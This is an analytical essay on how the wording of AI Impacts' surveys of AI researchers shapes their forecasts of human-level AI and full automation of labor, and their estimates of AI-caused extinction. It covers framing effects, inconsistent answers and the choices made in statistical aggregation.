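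A rough calculation supports this. If everyone with "a particular interest" in the subject, 10.3% of the sample, gave an estimate above the median and were excluded, 103 of every 1,000 answers would be removed, all from the upper half. The new median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, that answer is still 5%.

People selected by their interest in the risk can give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same extinction question to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in the ESPAI. Their choice to attend probably explains part of the gap, but they also weren't a sample of AI researchers and answered more than two years later.

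Grace's argument is less effective against the possibility that skeptics declined to take part. Dietterich had thought about the subject and declined because of the questions, and removing worried respondents doesn't correct for the absence of people like him. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey to give their reasons. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve responses are too few to tell how common principled refusals are. The invitation was vague, however, which should have kept most people from declining because of questions they hadn't seen.

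The argument defends the sample fairly well, but it makes the doubt about considered belief harder to dismiss. The 5% figure doesn't depend on committed worriers, because people who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median. Most of them can hardly have held that forecast already, so they must have worked it out, or simply picked it, when they saw the question.

Researchers who have never thought about extinction might still have good reasons for answering 5%. They know a lot about how AI systems behave, and that knowledge could lead them to roughly the same estimate as colleagues who have studied the risk. Or both groups may have been influenced by the same news coverage. The 2023 survey followed two widely publicized open letters about AI risk, but the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, before either letter appeared. Many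 people may also write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", an opinion someone could hold with or without much thought.

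## How wording changes forecasts of when AI will match people

A researcher who already has a date in mind for human-level AI should give roughly the same date however a survey asks for it. The ESPAI tests this with two split-ballot experiments. One varies whether respondents give years or probabilities, and the other whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. In both, the wording changes the forecasts by decades. Psychologists call such a difference a framing effect when both wordings are requests for the same information. The first experiment clearly meets that condition, but whether the second does is open to dispute.

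### Years or probabilities

In 2023, 875 respondents forecast HLMI in the fixed-probabilities framing and 837 in the fixed-years framing. Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers into a separate forecast. The fixed-probabilities forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, and the fixed-years forecast reached it after 34 years.

The difference appears in the respondents' raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. Tom Adamczewski lists the median answers in his reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts.

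| Framing | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

(The HLMI question asks about 40 years and the others about 50 because of a slip in an earlier edition, which AI Impacts kept so that the results would stay comparable.)

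The two HLMI rows can't both describe the same set of beliefs. In the fixed-probabilities group, at least half the respondents thought the chance of HLMI would reach 50% within 20 years. Software assigned the framings at random, so about half of the other group should have thought the same and answered 50% or more when asked about 20 years, but that group's median answer was 30%.

Random guessing doesn't explain this, because it would have pulled the median towards 50%, and the median at 20 years was well below that. Either the fixed-years question leads people to give lower probabilities, or the fixed-probabilities question leads them to give earlier years.

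The framing also affects forecasts for single occupations. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. In the fixed-years framing, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, only about 15% of respondents gave a later date for a 50% chance.

Earlier surveys found the same effect. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) called the framings logically equivalent but found that respondents answered them differently on every forecasting question. After adjustment for region, seniority and other characteristics, HLMI forecasts were about 29% shorter when the question fixed the probabilities rather than the years, a difference that was only just statistically significant. In the 2022 survey, fixing the years also produced later dates.

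A separate team found the same effect in a 2019 survey of 289 conference authors, which used a somewhat easier definition of human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that fixed probabilities made forecasts 57% shorter, but its regression table implies 43%. The table gives a coefficient of −0.570 for the logarithm of the number of years, and *e* to the power of −0.57 is about 0.57, so the forecasts were 57% as long as the others, or 43% shorter. The team asks anyone who cites its regressions to add that none of the significant results would survive a correction for testing many variables at once. That matters less for this result than for the others, because the framing was randomly assigned and earlier work had found the same effect.

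Wording had a less consistent effect in a 2024 survey on a different subject. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when an AI system would exist that has experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. When the question fixed the probabilities and asked for dates, the median researcher gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. When it fixed the dates and asked for probabilities, the medians were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Fixing the dates therefore led to a lower probability for 2100, as in the ESPAI, but a slightly higher one for the next decade. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the typical date for a 50% chance did not differ significantly between the two framings. Their test appears to pool researchers with the public, so it doesn't show that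 researchers alone were unaffected.

Nobody has established why the ESPAI's two framings give different dates. One possibility is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will. A skeptic can type "never", and a few do, but it is easier to write 0% when asked about a particular year. Dreksler and colleagues, whose fixed-probabilities question did not allow "never", suspect that this made some of their forecasts too early. People may also take the years named in a question as a hint about what is reasonable. A survey could test this by asking half of its sample about 10, 20 and 40 years from now and the other half about 20, 50 and 100. If respondents were reporting forecasts they already held, both halves would give the same probability for 20 years.

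### Tasks or occupations

The second experiment has a larger effect. These are the combined forecasts from three editions, as Grace and colleagues report them:

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

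The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) appears even in groups whose forecasts differ widely, so it doesn't come from one unusual group of respondents. In 2016, people who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169.

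Taken literally, the definitions give no reason for FAOL to come later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. FAOL even requires slightly less, because people only have to be able to build the machines.

Other forecasts conflict with the HLMI date in the same way. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 24 years, but put the same chance of AI solving a long-standing problem in mathematics at 27 years, even though HLMI includes every task. That difference is small enough to ignore, but the one for AI researchers' own job is not. In 2016, the forecast for automating that job ranged from 80 to 124 years depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 45 years for HLMI.

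Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. Their January 2024 preprint and later journal article together mention several possible causes, and other survey results are relevant to each.

**The condition that science continues.** People who expect a war or a collapse might give later dates for FAOL, because only the HLMI question includes this condition. The size of the gap makes this hard to believe. Let *H* be the chance of HLMI by some year if science continues, *F* the chance of FAOL by that year, and *d* the chance of a major disruption before then. If the two milestones are really the same event, then

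*F* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *H*, and so *d* ≥ 1 − *F*/*H*

In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave a mean probability of 18.3% for HLMI within ten years and 6.0% for FAOL. Disruption alone could explain the difference only if respondents saw, on average, at least a 67% chance of a major disruption to science in that time. Some may well expect one, but most would have to for this explanation to hold.

Respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) just after naming a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. This could easily make FAOL seem further away, because they have a very difficult case in mind. Forecasts for the last job and for FAOL also move together. Between 2022 and 2023, the average fixed-probabilities answer, excluding extreme values, fell by 32 years for the last job and 38 for FAOL, but by only 12 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

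The HLMI question asks about every task, so it also covers the most difficult ones. A respondent who considered the question carefully would look for the hardest task without being prompted. If naming a difficult job explains the gap, then many people answering about HLMI had not thought of one. We would expect this under Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from whatever considerations happen to be on their minds.

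In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. This would explain the gap between the two forecasts only if respondents also expected physical work to take a very long time to automate, and they don't. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could wire a new house within 17 years, sooner than they expected machines to prove publishable theorems. When they named jobs likely to be among the last automated, the largest group of answers (91) was in computing and mathematics, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). In 2016, respondents from every region expected machines to replace surgeons decades before AI researchers.

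Some respondents probably forecast when employers will replace people, rather than when machines could do the work. But in 2016 the forecasts for truck drivers were only 10 to 13 years, which leaves little time for an industry to change its equipment. The longest forecast for a particular job was for AI researchers, whose employers could adopt such machines faster than almost anyone.

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when narrow milestones would be "achieved and made public", whereas the 2016 question was when they would be feasible. The 2019 standard is harder to meet, yet the forecasts were earlier for 13 of 18 milestones. Advances in AI between the surveys may have made the forecasts earlier, but the results don't suggest that researchers expect a long delay between a milestone becoming feasible and being achieved.

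The difference in forecasts may reflect a real difference in meaning, because researchers may think that a job is more than a list of tasks. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of running a machine-learning study and writing it up for a leading conference within 19 years, yet the date for replacing AI researchers was later than the one for HLMI. They know this job well, and may reasonably think that choosing what to study, noticing that a result is wrong and training students are harder to automate than writing a paper. Those are tasks too, but "every task" may make people think of self-contained exercises like the ones AI researchers use to test their systems.

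Zhang and colleagues' definition of human-level AI only partly fits this. It covered more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in a database of what current occupations require, so it tied tasks to real jobs and included manual work. It also left out the condition about science. The combined forecast was still 2060, close to the HLMI dates and far from the FAOL dates. However, the definition let respondents exclude the hardest tenth of tasks and compared machines only with the median worker. The last few jobs may be the reason the FAOL forecasts fall in the next century.

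*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but wrongly defines HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. If the ESPAI had used it, a sizable gap would make sense, because carrying out most professions as well as a typical human is much easier than carrying out all of them better.

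No edition of the survey has varied the suspected causes one at a time. The following changes to the questionnaire, each made for a random half of respondents, would separate their effects.

| Explanation | Change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Science continues | Add the condition to the FAOL question | FAOL moves earlier |
| Occupations come first | Ask about FAOL before any single occupation | FAOL moves earlier |
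| Hard cases come to mind | Have people name the last task before they forecast HLMI | HLMI moves later |
| Physical work | State that "every task" includes manual work | HLMI moves later |
| Adoption | Check that people have understood "feasibility" before they forecast FAOL | FAOL moves earlier |
| Difference in meaning | Ask the same person about both and let them revise | They keep both dates and can say why |

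The last change would be the most informative about considered belief. Each respondent currently forecasts only one of the milestones, so we don't know whether anyone believes both 2047 and 2116. People who had never compared the milestones might move the dates closer together once they saw both. Others might defend the gap with an argument about what jobs involve.

Answers to a different set of questions give some indirect support to the earlier date. AI Impacts asks respondents how long they have worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If progress continues at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't settle which date is right, because human-level performance in most areas of AI research is not the same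 as human-level performance at everything. But respondents based these answers on their own experience.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Both experiments compare groups, so neither can show that any individual was inconsistent. Checking for probabilities that fall as time passes can. In 2023, 206 people gave such answers, 555 in all, and Grace and colleagues discarded them. (Elsewhere in the appendix the number of people is 196.)

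They found this mistake among 7.5% of the 2,752 people whose timing answers they checked, but on only 3.1% of the 17,793 questions. In 2022 the figures were 5.3% of people and 1.8% of questions. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 12 of the roughly 310 people who answered the forecasting questions made the same mistake.

The mistakes were concentrated in a few people. Respondents faced six or seven of these questions on average, and those who made mistakes made nearly three each. This looks more like a misunderstanding than carelessness. For example, someone might read "in 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years from now" and divide 100% among the periods. Grace and colleagues suspected something of this kind, and threw out another 117 answers whose probabilities added up to exactly 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities on a different question.

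The check also limits how many answers can have been blind guesses. Three different numbers picked at random will be in rising order only one time in six, so if 3.1% of answers failed, at most about 4% can have been random in that sense. But anyone who knows that the numbers have to rise can pass, including someone who makes them up on the spot. The check detects people who misread or ignored the question, but it is little evidence of whether the rest had a forecast beforehand.

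### From three answers to a headline year

The published dates also depend on how analysts fit curves to the answers, combine the curves and decide which questions belong together. Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts tests how much each step matters.

The shape of the individual curves has very little effect on the combined forecast. The gamma curves in the original analysis have only two adjustable parameters, so they generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and some fit poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but their fitted curve gives 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed.

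How analysts combine the curves matters more, though mainly away from the middle. They can't average the years people give, because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, which three "never" answers could produce. Averaging the probabilities for each year, as the original analysis does, avoids this but is still sensitive to people who think a milestone is extremely remote. If three respondents in ten give FAOL no chance, the average can never rise above 70%. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year, which in this example could still reach 100%.

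He also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving them equal weight, on the grounds that they are two framings of one question. The results look like this:

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

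(His rerun of the original method puts a 50% chance of FAOL in 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116.)

Nearly all of the change from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the questions. For each question on its own, his method gives almost the same 50% year as the original method. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference when they reanalyzed the 2016 data with their own method, which gave 2058 for HLMI, compared with 2061 in the original analysis.

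Adamczewski argues for merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts because readers will remember one date, and publishing two lets them choose which. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 results, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both. The original authors already merge framings, since their 2047 date combines a fixed-probabilities forecast of about 2040 with a fixed-years forecast of about 2057.

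Merging is harder to defend if tasks and occupations mean different things to respondents, because 2073 would then be the date of neither event. Even if they mean the same thing, a date halfway between two conflicting sets of answers only stops writers from quoting whichever date they prefer, and doesn't measure researchers' beliefs any better. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement, and has very little confidence in using the median.

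The analysts' choices would matter far less if respondents' answers were stable. Merging HLMI with FAOL moves the headline forecast by 26 years only because the two wordings produced such different dates. Better statistics can't remove this instability, because it is in the answers themselves.

### What the framing effects prove

The years-or-probabilities experiment is stronger evidence about belief than the occupations experiment, although its effect is smaller. Both groups forecast the same event under the same definition, so they had no good reason to answer differently. The difference shows that researchers weren't simply reporting a forecast they already had in mind under either wording. The occupations experiment could show the same thing, or its effect could partly reflect a sensible distinction that respondents made.

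Neither experiment shows that all the respondents lacked a forecast. The answers about retail salespeople give a rough minimum for the share affected by the wording. With fixed probabilities, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043. With fixed years, a quarter gave 2043 a chance of 30% or less, so at most 75% can have put it at 50% or more. At least 10% would therefore have answered differently under the other framing. If few respondents wrote exactly 50%, the minimum is closer to 35%. The true share could be much higher, but these figures are consistent with a large group whose views didn't depend on the wording.

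Answers that depend on wording can still be informative. Someone who estimates the length of a wall in feet and then in meters may give two inconsistent figures and still know that the wall is longer than a car. In the ESPAI, the HLMI and FAOL forecasts both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. HLMI moved so much that even the 2023 fixed-years forecast (34 years) was shorter than the 2022 forecast for both framings combined (37 years). Comparisons between editions are safer than any single date, because any bias from the wording should affect both editions in much the same way.

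Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave half of them an extra example about bias in AI models. The two groups gave practically the same answers. Researchers may have firmer views about whether safety deserves more attention than about when machines will overtake them.

The published data could also show whether framing has less effect on people who have thought about timing. In 2016, 39% of respondents told Grace and colleagues they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and later editions asked the same question. If those people give similar dates in both framings, then the 17-year difference comes mostly from respondents who were working out an answer for the first time. If their dates differ between framings as much as everyone else's, then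 even researchers who have thought hard about the question don't have a settled date.

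## Whether answers about extinction agree with one another

The timing experiments used different wordings for the same or nearly the same event, so consistent answers would have matched. The extinction questions instead describe events that differ in a known way, and by the rules of probability some of these events can't be more likely than others. A researcher with a considered view of the risk should give answers that fit those rules.

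Each respondent gets one of the three extinction questions: a general one about "future AI advances", one about extinction through loss of control, or one about extinction within 100 years. AI Impacts introduced the 100-year question in 2023. Everyone also gets the long-run value question, where one of the five outcomes is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Grace and colleagues report these results:

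| Question | Edition | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |
| Long-run value, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – |
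| Long-run value, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – |

If machines that people can't control wipe out humanity, then AI has wiped out humanity. The reverse doesn't hold, because an obedient AI could help its owners make a weapon that kills everyone. Extinction through loss of control is therefore only a part of extinction through AI, and so is extinction through AI within the next 100 years. For any one person,

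*P*(loss of control, any time) ≤ *P*(any AI cause, any time)

*P*(any AI cause, within 100 years) ≤ *P*(any AI cause, any time)

The 2023 means satisfy the second rule and break the first.

### A part that seems more likely than the whole

The loss-of-control question had a mean of 19.4% in 2023, against 16.2% for the general question. Software had formed the groups at random, so their average views should have been the same apart from chance. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance alone, follows from the standard deviations and the group sizes:

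√(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The gap of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error. If the two wordings drew the same average answer, a gap that big would occur less than 1% of the time. The 2022 gap was in the same direction, at 4.8 points, but its standard error was 2.7, so chance alone could explain it. Pooling the two editions gives a gap of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1.

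Even equal means would have been odd, because researchers worry about other ways that AI could do enormous damage. In 2023, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. If respondents attributed three quarters of the total risk to loss of control, the loss-of-control mean should have been about 12%, and the wording would have raised it by 7 points rather than 3.

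The medians exaggerate the effect. The median was 5% in the general group and 10% in the loss-of-control group, but Grace and colleagues also report that 47% of the general group gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of the loss-of-control group. Because many people choose either 5% or 10%, the median moves from one to the other once the share giving at least 10% passes half, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double it.

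In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction effect, a general tendency to rate a combination of events as more likely than one of the events alone. They had asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would also happen that year. The second group's estimates were typically more than three times as high, although every future that includes both events also includes the suspension.

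The invasion gave the second group of forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which the first group had to think of themselves. The phrase "human inability to control" may likewise give researchers a reason for extinction. Those who read only "future AI advances" have to think of a way these could cause extinction, and may not find a convincing one. Zaller and Feldman's theory would also predict this, since the longer wording brings to mind a consideration that readers of the shorter one may not think of.

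Respondents may instead have had settled views but misread the questions. Some may have taken "future AI advances" to mean the next few years of improvements and "future advanced AI systems" to mean something much more powerful, in which case they could coherently give the second a higher probability. Others may have taken the loss of control as given. Someone who sees a 50% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 20% chance of extinction if so, should answer 10%, but they would answer 20% if they read the question as "given that people can't control these systems, how likely is extinction?" Either misreading would mean that the questions don't measure what they appear to measure.

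AI Impacts could separate these explanations by adding a version of the question about "future advanced AI systems" that doesn't mention control. If the mean answer were near 19%, the word "advanced" would explain the difference. If it were near 16%, the better explanation would be that the control wording suggests a cause, or that respondents read that cause as a condition.

No ESPAI respondent answered both questions, so none contradicted themselves. But because the questions were assigned at random, the 3.2-point gap between the mean answers shows that at least some people would have given a higher number to the narrower question than to the broader one if asked each separately. It doesn't identify those people, and it only loosely limits how many there are. One person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so at least 3 people in 100 must be affected. If the wording raised the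 answers of those affected by 20 points and didn't change the rest, it affected about 16 in 100. People who would give incoherent answers to separate questions might correct them at once if they saw both together.

### What a 100-year limit changes

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median answer at 5%. The mean was 1.8 points lower than for the general question, with a standard error of 1.1, so that difference could be chance. The share of people giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, a drop that would rarely happen by chance. The time limit seems to have lowered some answers slightly.

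Grace sees the similarity of answers across the questions as a strength. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that the finding doesn't depend on how any one question was worded, because thousands of researchers answered four precise questions about outcomes like extinction and the medians were always 5% or 10%. The 2024 preprint goes further and calls the similarity of answers across questions, editions and groups of researchers robust evidence that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk.

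Similar answers to different questions can also be a sign that people overlooked the differences. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds polluted with oil. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. The number of birds made almost no difference, evidently because people pictured a bird covered in oil and named a sum that expressed how they felt about it. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Perhaps AI researchers similarly picture a catastrophe and write 5% whatever the question specifies.

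The 100-year question is a poor test of that possibility, because a coherent researcher could give nearly the same answer with or without the limit. In the comments on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader called it far-fetched, though logically possible, that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. The survey's forecasts support this if we use the earlier of its two milestones, HLMI, which has an 80% chance of arriving by 2110 in the combined forecast. Suppose that AI would cause extinction soon after HLMI or not at all, and that the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives. At least 80% of the risk would then fall within 100 years, so a mean of 16.2% with no time limit should become 13% or more with the limit, which is consistent with the actual figure of 14.4%.

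If we use the FAOL forecast instead of the HLMI one, the same reasoning implies a mean nearer 8%, because only about half the probability of FAOL falls within 100 years. The 14.4% figure then looks far too high. Whether respondents properly accounted for the time limit therefore depends on which of the two contradictory timelines we attribute to them.

A better test would use a time limit that should change the answers, such as ten years. Few people who expect human-level machines around 2047 can think that nearly all of the danger falls in the next ten years. If the median were still 5% and the mean about 15%, respondents would be ignoring the time limit. If the answers were much lower, Grace's reading would be much more convincing.

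Another test would divide the risk by cause. One group could estimate the chance of extinction through loss of control, another through deliberate misuse, and another through any other effect of AI. If the survey defined the causes so that they didn't overlap, the three means should add up to the mean for the general question. If each were about 16%, the total would be 48%, which would show that people were reacting to the idea of extinction by AI without much regard to how it happens.

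The loss-of-control question had a higher mean answer than the general one. The means would have been the same if respondents had completely ignored the difference between the questions, and a group of coherent forecasters would have given the loss-of-control question a lower mean. Respondents seem instead to have a rough sense of the danger, which a suggested cause can strengthen and a time limit can weaken slightly.

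### Two answers from the same people

The long-run value question is more useful for studying individuals because everyone answers both it and one extinction question. In 2023, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%. Near the end of the same survey, those who got the general extinction question gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average of 16.2%. The software chose that group at random, so its members' second answer must have been about 7 points higher on average than their first.

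The published figures imply that at least 15% of the loss-of-control group gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 25% chance, then gave extinction or disempowerment a 29% chance or more. The middle half of the group's answers about extinction or disempowerment spanned 29 points, so at least a quarter of the group answered 29% or more. On the earlier long-run value question, only about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a 25% chance or more.

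Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the different questions as mostly consistent. They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind may have been extinction or similar disempowerment, because the medians for the two kinds of question are close. The means are hard to reconcile with this, because the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment should then be somewhat below the 9% mean for extremely bad outcomes, and it was well above it.

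One difference between the questions is that the long-run value question tells respondents to assume HLMI will exist. That should normally push the gap the other way, because assuming the most powerful kind of AI ought to raise the estimated danger. If *h* is a person's probability that HLMI will ever exist, then

*P*(extinction) = *h* × *P*(extinction if HLMI exists) + (1 − *h*) × *P*(extinction if it doesn't)

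Suppose someone is 90% sure that HLMI will exist and gives answers that match the two means. Even if every extremely bad outcome counts as extinction, HLMI contributes only 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1 points. To reach 16.2%, they would have to believe that weaker AI has an 81% chance of causing extinction in the worlds where HLMI never arrives. A few people may expect weaker AI to cause a catastrophe before anyone can build HLMI, but most probably don't.

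### Is disempowerment extremely bad?

The wording of the outcomes could better explain the discrepancy. Some respondents may see disempowerment as "on balance bad" instead of "extremely bad". The "on balance bad" outcome received an average of 18%, which is more than enough to account for the missing 7 points. Others may not mind disempowerment at all. Another comment on the *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* post points out that the answers are logically consistent if some people think severe disempowerment would be good. Someone who expects machines to govern wisely and kindly could give a high answer to the extinction question and a low one for extremely bad outcomes.

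Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the extinction questions mention disempowerment because the survey is about the effective end of humanity, whether or not every last person dies. This makes it impossible to tell how much of an answer refers to literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that this share is low, since some respondents mention other catastrophes in written comments and, anecdotally, AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. The FAQ also notes that the phrases about extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind.

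Someone may have a considered belief about extinction but none about disempowerment, or may never have decided how much disempowerment would count as severe. For example, humans might hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines make them better. Two people who agree completely about what will happen could still disagree about when humans have permanently lost their power, and so give very different probabilities.

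A survey could resolve this by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately, then having respondents rate disempowerment on the scale from extremely good to extremely bad. If the people with the largest gaps between their answers are also the ones who consider disempowerment tolerable, their answers only seem inconsistent.

### Five boxes or one

The form of the questions could also produce the gap. The long-run value question asks people to divide 100% among a list of outcomes. Psychologists have found that people doing this tend to start from an even split and adjust too little, so an outcome's probability depends on how the list divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the list needn't be explicit. People gave a higher probability that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week when the question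 led them to think of two possibilities (Sunday will be the hottest or it won't) than when it led them to think of seven (any day could be the hottest).

An even split among five outcomes gives each of them 20%. An extinction question has only two possible outcomes, extinction or no extinction, so an even split gives 50%. If people's answers are a mixture of their real estimate *p* and an even split among *k* outcomes, and the split has weight *w*, then

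answer = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w*/*k*

The means of 9% and 16.2% fit this formula with a weight of 0.24 and a real estimate of about 5.5%. On this account, the answers to both questions overstate the danger that respondents see, and the answers to the extinction question overstate it more.

Partition dependence probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it. If every respondent gave the even split a weight of 0.24, nobody would answer the general question with less than 12%, yet more than half did. About a quarter of respondents might instead answer close to the even split of 50% while the rest ignore it, but this is only just possible. The median answer to the general question was 5% and the middle half of answers spanned 19 points, so at most a quarter of respondents can have answered above 24%. The answers near 50% would take up almost all of that quarter, leaving hardly any respondents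 who had thought about the matter and concluded that the risk was high.

Most respondents (64%) gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. People who split their answers among whatever boxes they are given would do this, but so would people who are truly unsure how AI will turn out. To distinguish them, a survey could give half its respondents separate boxes for human extinction and other extremely bad outcomes. The two boxes together should get the same total as the single box does now, unless people assign more probability to extremely bad outcomes just because there is an extra box for them.

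Answers may also depend on whether people choose from ranges or fill in a blank. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where the organizers asked a version of the general question, with the word "unimpeded" added, and gave people ranges to choose from. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range. The ranges may have pulled some people towards the middle, but the audience differed from the ESPAI's respondents in too many ways to measure how much.

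The list of outcomes in a question can't be all that determines the answers. According to Grace and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey used the same five kinds of outcome as the ESPAI but got a median of 2% for the last one, compared with the ESPAI's 5%. AI Impacts describes the 2019 question as similar but not identical to its own.

### Why the gap was smaller in 2022

All of these explanations should also have applied in 2022, because the wording was the same. But that year the long-run value question's mean for an extremely bad outcome was 14%, close to the general question's 15.7%. A year later it had fallen to 9%, while the general question's mean had hardly changed. The 2022 gap is uncertain because the general question had only 149 answers, but the five-point fall is too large to be explained by chance.

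Another possible cause is that AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023 and added new ones about a range of risks. The half of respondents who considered everyday risks first had just thought about harms much less severe than the end of humanity, and may have moved some probability from the extreme outcomes to the middle ones. The average for extremely good outcomes also fell, as it would have if respondents had done this.

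If that is right, the fall should appear mainly among people who saw the everyday risks first. AI Impacts has published anonymized answers that should allow this comparison. They could also show how many respondents gave extinction a higher probability than an extremely bad outcome, and whether the same people had given impossible answers about timing. Very large changes in a few people's answers from one question to the next would suggest that some respondents misread a question, while small changes in most people's answers would suggest that they worked out a new number each time.

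Respondents may also have changed their minds during the survey. By the time they reached the extinction question, they had spent perhaps ten minutes thinking about where AI might lead. A higher answer at the end could reflect reasons they hadn't thought of at the start. If so, the second answer was better considered, but they were still forming a view when they gave the first.

### Does the typical researcher put the risk at 5% or more?

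Grace infers only, in the AI Impacts FAQ, that the median view across all respondents puts the total risk at 5% or more. The median answer was at least 5% in every group. Respondents asked about the next 100 years would presumably put the risk at any time at least as high, and those asked about loss of control would presumably put the risk from all AI causes at least as high.

Part of this follows from arithmetic and doesn't require respondents to be coherent. If at least half of the people asked each question answered 5% or more, then so did at least half of all respondents.

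Inferring answers to the general question from answers to the narrower ones assumes that people's answers are coherent, and this assumption fails for the loss-of-control group. If everyone judged the whole at least as likely as the part, the mean for the general question would be at least as high as the mean for loss of control, but it was 3 points lower. Presumably, some of the people who put loss of control at 5% or more would have given less than 5% to the general question. Inferring answers about any time from answers about the next 100 years is safer, because those two groups' answers differ in the direction logic requires.

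On the long-run value question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, assuming that HLMI would exist. These answers don't by themselves give the overall chance of such an outcome from HLMI, which also depends on how likely HLMI is. Someone who answers 5% under that assumption and gives HLMI a 90% chance of existing is committed to only a 4.5% chance overall.

Grace's conclusion doesn't depend on any of these steps. The 1,321 people who got the general question are a random sample of the respondents, and their median answer was 5%. If everyone had received that question, the median would very probably have been about the same. The other groups provide useful evidence for a different claim, that the answer stays around 5% to 10% when the wording changes.

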